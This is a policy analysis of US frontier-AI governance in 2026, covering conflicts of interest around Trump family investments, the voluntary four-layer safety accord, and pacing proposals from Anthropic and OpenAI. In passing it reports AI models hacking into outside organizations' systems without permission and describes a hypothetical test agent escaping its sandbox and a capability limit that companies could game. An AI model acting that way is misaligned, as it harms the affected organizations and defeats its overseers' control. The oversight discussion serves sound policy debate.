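SpaceX has a closer connection to AI regulation because Elon Musk merged it with his AI company, xAI, in 2026. If 1789 Capital kept its SpaceX shares, Trump Jr. has an interest in a company that frontier AI rules would cover. But Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, so the president was arguing against the head of a company his son's firm had invested in.

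The August letter names several smaller awards. American Ventures backed Foundation Future Industries, and 1789 Capital backed the rest.

| Company | Award | Would lighter AI regulation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadrian, automated factories | Army contract worth $80 million and Navy contract worth $900 million, March 2026 | Hardly; it depends on military orders |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $45 million from the Pentagon's research agency, April 2025 | Yes, if AI companies bought more chips |
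| PsiQuantum, quantum computers | $10.8 million, April 2025; $125 million, July 2026 | No |
| Foundation Future Industries, humanoid robots | $24 million in military research contracts, April 2026 | Perhaps, if the rules covered military robots |
| Firehawk Aerospace, rocket engines | $4.9 million, August 2025 | No |
| Aeon Industrial, missiles and autonomous targeting | $250,800, April 2025 | Perhaps, if the rules covered targeting |

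PsiQuantum received its first award in the table five months before 1789 Capital invested, so the firm's stake can't have caused that award. The $125 million came after the investment, but PsiQuantum had worked with an Air Force laboratory since 2022.

A Trump Organization spokesperson described the brothers as "passive, minority investors" with no role in government contracts. The White House has said there are "no conflicts of interest", which is hard to defend because a conflict can exist without wrongdoing. The Post found no evidence that either brother had improperly used political connections to help his companies.

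### Officials with investments

Section 208 does apply to the president's appointees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, owned xAI shares that he had valued at $500,000 to $1 million. In July 2025, while he oversaw its AI work, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth $2 million initially and up to $200 million in total. The federal ethics office made him sell the shares, and he earned as much as $24 million from them, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, which cites his financial disclosure and reporting by the Guardian.

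This is a more serious conflict than most of the family's. Michael personally owned shares in a company that his department was paying, and the contract may have made them more valuable. Most of the gain probably came from investors' general enthusiasm for xAI, since $200 million is small for a company of its size. It is unclear how far he took part in choosing xAI. It is also unclear whether he still held the shares when he began negotiating with Anthropic, one of its competitors, because the letter doesn't give the date of the sale.

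Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, founded the investment firm Cerberus, which owns Stratolaunch. In February 2026, Stratolaunch announced a $90.8 million Pentagon contract for flight tests of hypersonic technology, work that has little to do with AI regulation. Feinberg gave up his own stake but reserved the right to move it into trusts for his adult children. Section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, doesn't count adult children's finances, so this could keep the money in the family while complying with the law.

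David Sacks had the strongest direct influence on AI policy. In 2025, while he was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, the White House gave him ethics waivers for both subjects. The law allows a waiver if an official's financial interest isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. That November, the New York Times reported that Sacks and his firm had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article's suggestion that he was profiting from his position.

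He had sold some of his largest AI holdings, and "ties to AI" is a loose phrase that now fits most technology companies. But many of those companies would gain from light regulation, so his conflict bears more directly on the September dispute than a stake in a drone maker does. A waiver lets an official legally take part in a decision, but it doesn't remove the financial interest.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

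Days before Trump's second inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. By then the administration had agreed to give the Emirates access to large numbers of advanced American AI chips, as The New American's *UAE Royal's Investment in Trump Crypto Firm* recounts.

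Trump said he didn't know about the investment, adding, "My sons are handling that." The White House denied any conflict. The administration also had a policy reason for the chip deal, which was to get friendly countries to build their AI on American technology instead of Chinese technology. No public evidence shows that the Emirates used the investment to buy approval for the chips.

Even so, this looks worse than most of the domestic deals, because a senior official of a foreign government put a very large sum into the president's family business, and the president then gave that official's country something it badly wanted. But the interest here is in looser export controls, and the September posts were about domestic safety rules.

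### Whether money explains the posts

No published document, testimony or reported conversation links any of these investments to what Trump wrote on September 14. Reich and others inferred a motive because the family stood to gain.

That inference is weak because Trump's policies could have shaped the investments instead. He favored fast AI development from the start of his term, before most of these investments. The Financial Times article *Trump sons back $1bn vehicle targeting sectors championed by US president* described the industries American Ventures invests in as ones the White House was championing. The sons may have bought what their father's policies were likely to help. They would still be profiting from his presidency, but that wouldn't require him to have chosen a policy for their benefit.

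Trump has also acted against his family's apparent interests. In November his administration required licenses to export advanced chips to several more countries, which could reduce Nvidia's sales. But he also defended data centers weeks before an election, even though they were unpopular. A private motive would help explain that, as would a sincere belief that the country needs them.

Trump and Sacks used the same kind of argument against the AI companies when they treated a financial motive as a reason to doubt the companies' warnings. If that argument is fair, it also applies to Trump's reassurances. If Amodei can profit from regulation and still be sincere, Trump can own chip stocks and still believe the danger is a hoax. In both cases, the financial interest is a reason to check their claims against other evidence.

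The conflict of interest can also do harm without any plan by the family. An expert quoted in the lawmakers' letter thought federal officials could reasonably believe that acting against the Trumps' financial interests is dangerous. If a Commerce Department official deciding how strictly to test new models knows that a slowdown would lower the value of the president's shares and his son's land, she might choose milder tests without anyone telling her to, and investigators would find no order.

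Trump told the New York Times in January that he had "found out that nobody cared" about conflicts of interest, The Journal reported. But in an August Reuters poll, 69% of Americans, including half of Republicans, said they thought his business interests influenced his decisions as president, according to a summary by Senate Democrats. The poll measured public distrust, and respondents had no inside knowledge of his motives.

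House Republicans blocked an attempt to subpoena Trump Jr. about Vulcan, but more evidence may appear after Democrats take control of the committees in January 2027. Senators have considered barring the Office of Strategic Capital from buying stakes in companies that the president's family partly owns. Such a ban wouldn't by itself have stopped a loan like Vulcan's, and it wouldn't affect Trump's own shares.

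## The voluntary accord of September 29 and what followed

On September 29, 2026, fifteen days after calling the dangers of AI a hoax, Trump had lunch at the White House with a group of technology executives and signed a safety agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with six of them. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

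The voluntary accord creates no new legal requirements. It also omits Amodei's main request, a limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

### The four layers

The accord is about 300 words long, according to the German journalist Beckedahl's *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert* (2026). The signers first state their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then commit companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

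Large banks check themselves in much the same way. Suppose an AI company tests its agents in a sandbox, with an alarm that goes off if one reaches the internet. The first layer is installing the alarm. In the second, a separate team sets it off on purpose to see whether anyone responds. An outsider then repeats the test. Finally, the company's directors hear the results and, if nobody responded, make sure someone will next time.

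The first layer requires internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats, a broader scope than Trump's June executive order on testing models for hacking ability. Companies must also ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause followed several embarrassing disclosures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

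But the signers didn't define a frontier model or decide how much capability is too much. A company could find that its model is very good at designing viruses, record this and release the model anyway, and it would still have monitored the model's capabilities. The companies had also promised most of this before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks by March 2025.

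For the second layer, each company must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. But the accord doesn't give the team the authority to stop a test, and it doesn't protect team members from dismissal. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had people who could see the problem, but its executives didn't have to act on their warnings.

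*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves open how to design such a team. The team could examine only the models, or also the systems around them and how managers make decisions. A company could staff it with employees or hire outsiders. The public can't easily tell which of the six companies already had a team with real authority.

The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could approve controls that work as planned but are far too weak. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, licensed reviewers would judge whether the measures are good enough, but the accord has no equivalent reviewers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected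 that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

The signers didn't settle what the auditor may see or how often it must visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends audits that cover a company's information security, its safety decisions and the models that only its staff use. An auditor under the accord might examine all of these, or might only spend a week reading alarm logs. The paper also recommends oversight of the auditors and standard levels of assurance, so that readers know what a given audit can and can't conclude.

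Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But testing a model is different from auditing the company that built it. The accord's most useful effect may be that Google, Meta and xAI have also promised outside checks on their controls.

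The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024. Such a committee's power depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace a director who becomes too independent.

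The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Four of the six were already facing the subscribers' antitrust suit over alleged coordination, and Trump's signature doesn't give them antitrust immunity. They can probably discuss how to build a better sandbox safely, but discussing how long to delay the next model would be much riskier. That may be one reason the accord doesn't address the speed of development.

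Near the end of the accord, the signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This doesn't oblige anyone to act, but a senator who wants to turn the four layers into law can now point out that Trump signed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson was discouraging. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Johnson thought new technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. If proposals for AI laws go out of date that quickly, Congress has a good reason to let an agency update the details, but that isn't a reason to have no law.

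### "Morally binding"

Trump conceded that the accord isn't legally binding but called it "morally binding." That phrase normally describes a promise that people ought to keep even though no court will enforce it.

He gave two reasons to expect the companies to keep their word. He told reporters that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and predicted that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

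The first reason has some merit, because a company whose agents shut down a hospital would lose customers and face lawsuits. OpenAI was already facing a class action under a California computer-fraud law over the Hugging Face attack. But these consequences follow only from a disaster that people hear about, so a lucky company can neglect a precaution for years without facing them.

The second reason is weaker. Rivals can't see into each other's systems, and Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the July attack.

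To back up the accord, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and promised that "we are going to nab" people who misuse the models. The CIA has no law enforcement powers in the United States. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which could give the accord a little legal force. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-privacy agreements between the United States and Europe. It could bring a similar case against an AI company that advertised an outside auditor it didn't have, but probably not against one that hired a very lenient auditor.

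Trump also talked about a group of about ten people who would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that he was only considering the group and hadn't named any members. Trump expected to choose a new official to lead AI policy within three or four days, after consulting Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune.

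Ten people with access to every company's audit reports could do a lot of good, for example by noticing that five companies test a certain safeguard every week and the sixth never does. But Trump didn't explain what the group could see or what it could order a company to do. If he picks the members and can remove them, the group's independence will also depend on him. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, so the group might have to judge the company of one of the president's largest donors.

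### What happens to a company that breaks its promise

People discussing the accord used "self-policing", "audits" and "oversight" almost interchangeably. The differences are easiest to see when a company misbehaves. Suppose a company has promised to keep its test agents off the internet, but one gets out and explores another firm's network. The managers fix the flaw that let it out and tell nobody.

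If the company polices itself, its staff know what happened and its managers decide whether it matters. The public finds out only if the other firm notices or an employee leaks it.

If the company has made an audited commitment, an outside auditor may find the records in June and report them to the directors, who can demand changes or dismiss the managers. If the directors do nothing, the auditor can resign. A published report might also drive away customers and investors, but nobody has to pay a fine or stop testing.

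Under an enforceable rule, the government can punish the company regardless of what its directors and customers think. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If this incident counted as serious and the company hid it for 90 days past the deadline, a court could impose a penalty of up to $90 million, based on the bill's maximum of $1 million a day. Large penalties also give managers more reason to hide an incident, so such a law would work much better if auditors looked for hidden ones.

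The accord falls between self-policing and an audited commitment. It calls for an auditor, but the auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, and the company doesn't have to share them with anyone outside. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) had proposed a different arrangement, in which private auditors would do some of the examining while the government "alone imposes every binding consequence".

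Some evidence on how well AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies. Four more joined later, and by March 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one, by METR's count. All six of the accord's signers were among the twelve, which is encouraging, but publishing a policy is about the easiest promise to keep, and anyone can see whether a company has kept it. A promise to give an internal team the power to overrule an executive is harder to keep and harder for outsiders to check.

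### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. The libertarian Cato Institute gave qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

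The accord's supporters can also point out that six fiercely competing companies agreed on a text within weeks, while Congress was about to go home without voting on any AI safety bill.

Amodei has described one way that standards can spread without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few candidates do so, he wrote, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that job candidates know about and value, but it is less likely to improve the quality of audits that only a company's board reads.

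The critics mostly objected to trusting the companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) accepts a role for voluntary self-regulation, but only if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

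The accord's four layers seem sensible, and a good law might well include all of them. But the accord lacks anyone outside the company who would find out when a layer fails and could do something about it.

Public trust in the companies was low before the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, The Straits Times reported.

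### Whether Trump changed his position

Trump's policy hardly changed. NPR reported that on the morning of the signing, he said the government would not support "guardrails" or other restrictions and promised never to hold back a technology that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. His administration already preferred voluntary arrangements. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* had described the administration's earlier executive actions as "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first." *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many of the same companies had met at the White House on August 4 to discuss how the government would handle frontier models.

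The idea for the September meeting seems to have come from Johnson, before Trump's posts. On September 13, Johnson argued on two television programs that the companies had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe, and he wanted their leaders to meet with the president (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*), which is almost exactly what the accord gave him.

Trump's written comments on the danger are much harder to reconcile with the accord. On September 14 he dismissed fears of an AI takeover and "all other things bad" as a hoax. On September 29 he signed a document that treats cyberattacks, biological threats and disobedient models as real enough to need four layers of protection. Amodei, whom Trump had mocked two weeks earlier, also signed it and used the occasion to tell reporters that AI has "very real risks".

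The accord also conflicts with Trump's claim that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, since none of its four layers involves the president. He called the document "almost like a constitution", but constitutions exist partly because people don't want to rely on their leaders' character. According to Beckedahl, a reporter asked Trump whether protection from AI required anything more than people who love their country, and he said no. He still relied mainly on good people, but he now included the executives among them.

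The accord also had a simpler political benefit. Voters were worried about AI five weeks before the midterms, and Trump could point to the accord as action on the issue without having to support a law. He also announced that the companies would make "massive contributions" to communities near data centers, a promise separate from the safety commitments.

### After the signing

The four layers set no deadlines, so a company that hasn't hired an auditor isn't late. They also don't require companies to publish their audits, which makes progress hard for outsiders to follow.

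Anthropic has reported one concrete step. Amodei wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, which it had promised on September 12, before the accord existed. He credited the accord with advocating "similar steps across the industry". That is generous, because an auditor who visits twice a year would satisfy the accord without having an employee's access.

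The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". This is self-policing at its best, and it may have cost OpenAI a lot of money. But OpenAI had ignored its staff's warnings earlier that year, and nothing in the accord would stop it from doing so again.

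The accord also didn't end the argument about legislation. Sacks had treated it as settling the matter, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. But when Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, he conceded in a post that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the post.

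He objected to the draft's threshold, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. He expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, and he had a point. If a training run of that size costs $20 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $5 million in four years, which many startups can afford. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher, and its audits apply only to companies that also have large revenues and AI budgets. Congress could therefore address this objection and still pass a law.

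### Amodei's November plan

Amodei's new essay outlined a law based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three resemble the accord's layers, but a government would enforce them. The law would also let officials block risky training. Amodei still opposed a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

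The most original part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The more the model would have helped, the longer the wait delays the next one. If a new model doubles the speed of research, researchers who wait 90 days do 90 days' work at the old speed instead of 180. They need 45 days at the new speed to make up the difference, so the next model arrives 45 days late. If the new model speeds research up by only 10 percent, the delay is about eight days.

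So the wait slows progress only slightly when AI contributes little to AI research, but much more when it contributes a lot, which is when Amodei thinks people are most likely to lose control. Unlike a short delay before release, this wait affects every generation of models, so four delays of 45 days would add up to about six months. That could use up most of the American lead over China or exceed it. Amodei would therefore need either the agreement with China that he also wants or a larger lead than some estimates suggest.

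The plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine National Review. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to restrain.

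Speed limits could indeed help whichever companies are ahead when they begin, and Anthropic is one of them. Amodei wrote that his "Race to the Top" works better for a leading company. But the charge is awkward coming from someone who praised the accord, under which six of the industry's largest companies meet to write their own standards. Voluntary standards can't force a startup to comply, so they are less dangerous to competition than a bad law. But if customers or government agencies start to require them, startups will have to follow rules that their biggest competitors wrote, whereas a legislature can at least hear from startups before it passes a law.

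### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

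This differs from Amodei's waiting period because it depends on what a model can do rather than how many days have passed. Companies could move quickly if safety research went well, but would have to stop at the current limit if it stalled. The idea is attractive in principle, but it requires a measure of ability that every company accepts.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gives the correct word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. If it gives the correct word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the average (the square root of their product) is one quarter, so its perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so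 a limit would set a perplexity that no company's model could go below until the company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has fallen fairly steadily as models have improved. But it is an odd way to compare models with people, because language models were already better than people at guessing the next word several years ago, long before they could break into a company's network.

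Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

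Kaplan's objections seem strong, but they concern how the limit is measured. Companies could instead use a set of tests, including some of an AI's ability to hack and to speed up AI research. The harder problem, which the accord shares, arises if the companies make the agreement among themselves. Nobody could then force a company that passes a limit too early to stop, and a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restraint on competition.

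### The White House position in December

At the start of December, the White House's policy was much the same as in September. It wanted companies to police themselves, relied on existing law to deal with wrongdoers, and opposed strong new regulation. In his November speech to Asian and Pacific leaders, Trump had stopped describing every danger as imaginary, but he hadn't accepted that any of them required a law.

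The new Congress could test this position. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and one of the simplest bills they could send Trump would make the accord's four layers compulsory and require companies to show the audits to the government. He could veto it, but he would have to explain why steps he signed his name to, and thinks the companies are already taking, would do so much harm if the law required them.
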